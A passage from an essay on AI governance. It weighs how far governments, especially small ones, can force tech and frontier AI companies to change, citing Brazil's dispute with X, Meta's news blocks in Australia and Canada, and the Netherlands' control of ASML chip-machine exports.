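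China blocks Facebook and Instagram, and its treatment of Ant showed how firmly it can control Chinese companies. It has no authority over what OpenAI or Anthropic trains in California, but it influences them indirectly because Americans fear falling behind China.

Countries with large markets but no frontier companies can sometimes win a direct confrontation. In August 2024 a Brazilian judge blocked Musk's social network X for defying court orders and froze Starlink's Brazilian accounts to collect X's fines. X complied and returned in October. Australia and Canada have done less well. When Australia proposed to make Facebook pay for news in 2021, the company blocked news there for about a week, until the government amended its bill. In 2023 Meta blocked news in Canada over a similar law.

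A small country can only get a company to make changes that cost it less than leaving would. Suppose New Zealand provides 0.3% of Meta's revenue, or about $600 million a year, and wants to stop an AI study assistant from sending unprompted messages to teenagers. If changing the product in New Zealand would cost Meta $20 million a year, Meta will probably do it. If New Zealand demanded a redesign that Meta could only make worldwide, at a cost of $2 billion a year, Meta would lose less by withdrawing. New Zealand can therefore protect its own users from some harms but cannot decide how Meta builds its products for everyone else.

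New Zealand has even less influence over catastrophic risk. It could ban a dangerous model within its borders, but someone elsewhere could still use the model to design a weapon that reaches New Zealand, and refusing to buy from the company would not stop the training. For this kind of harm, the fifth premise is close to true for most governments acting alone.

Smaller states could act together, or use something the companies need. The Netherlands has a smaller economy than Brazil, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export them. A government in that position could slow every frontier AI company at once. So far the Netherlands has used its licences mainly to restrict sales to China, under pressure from the United States.
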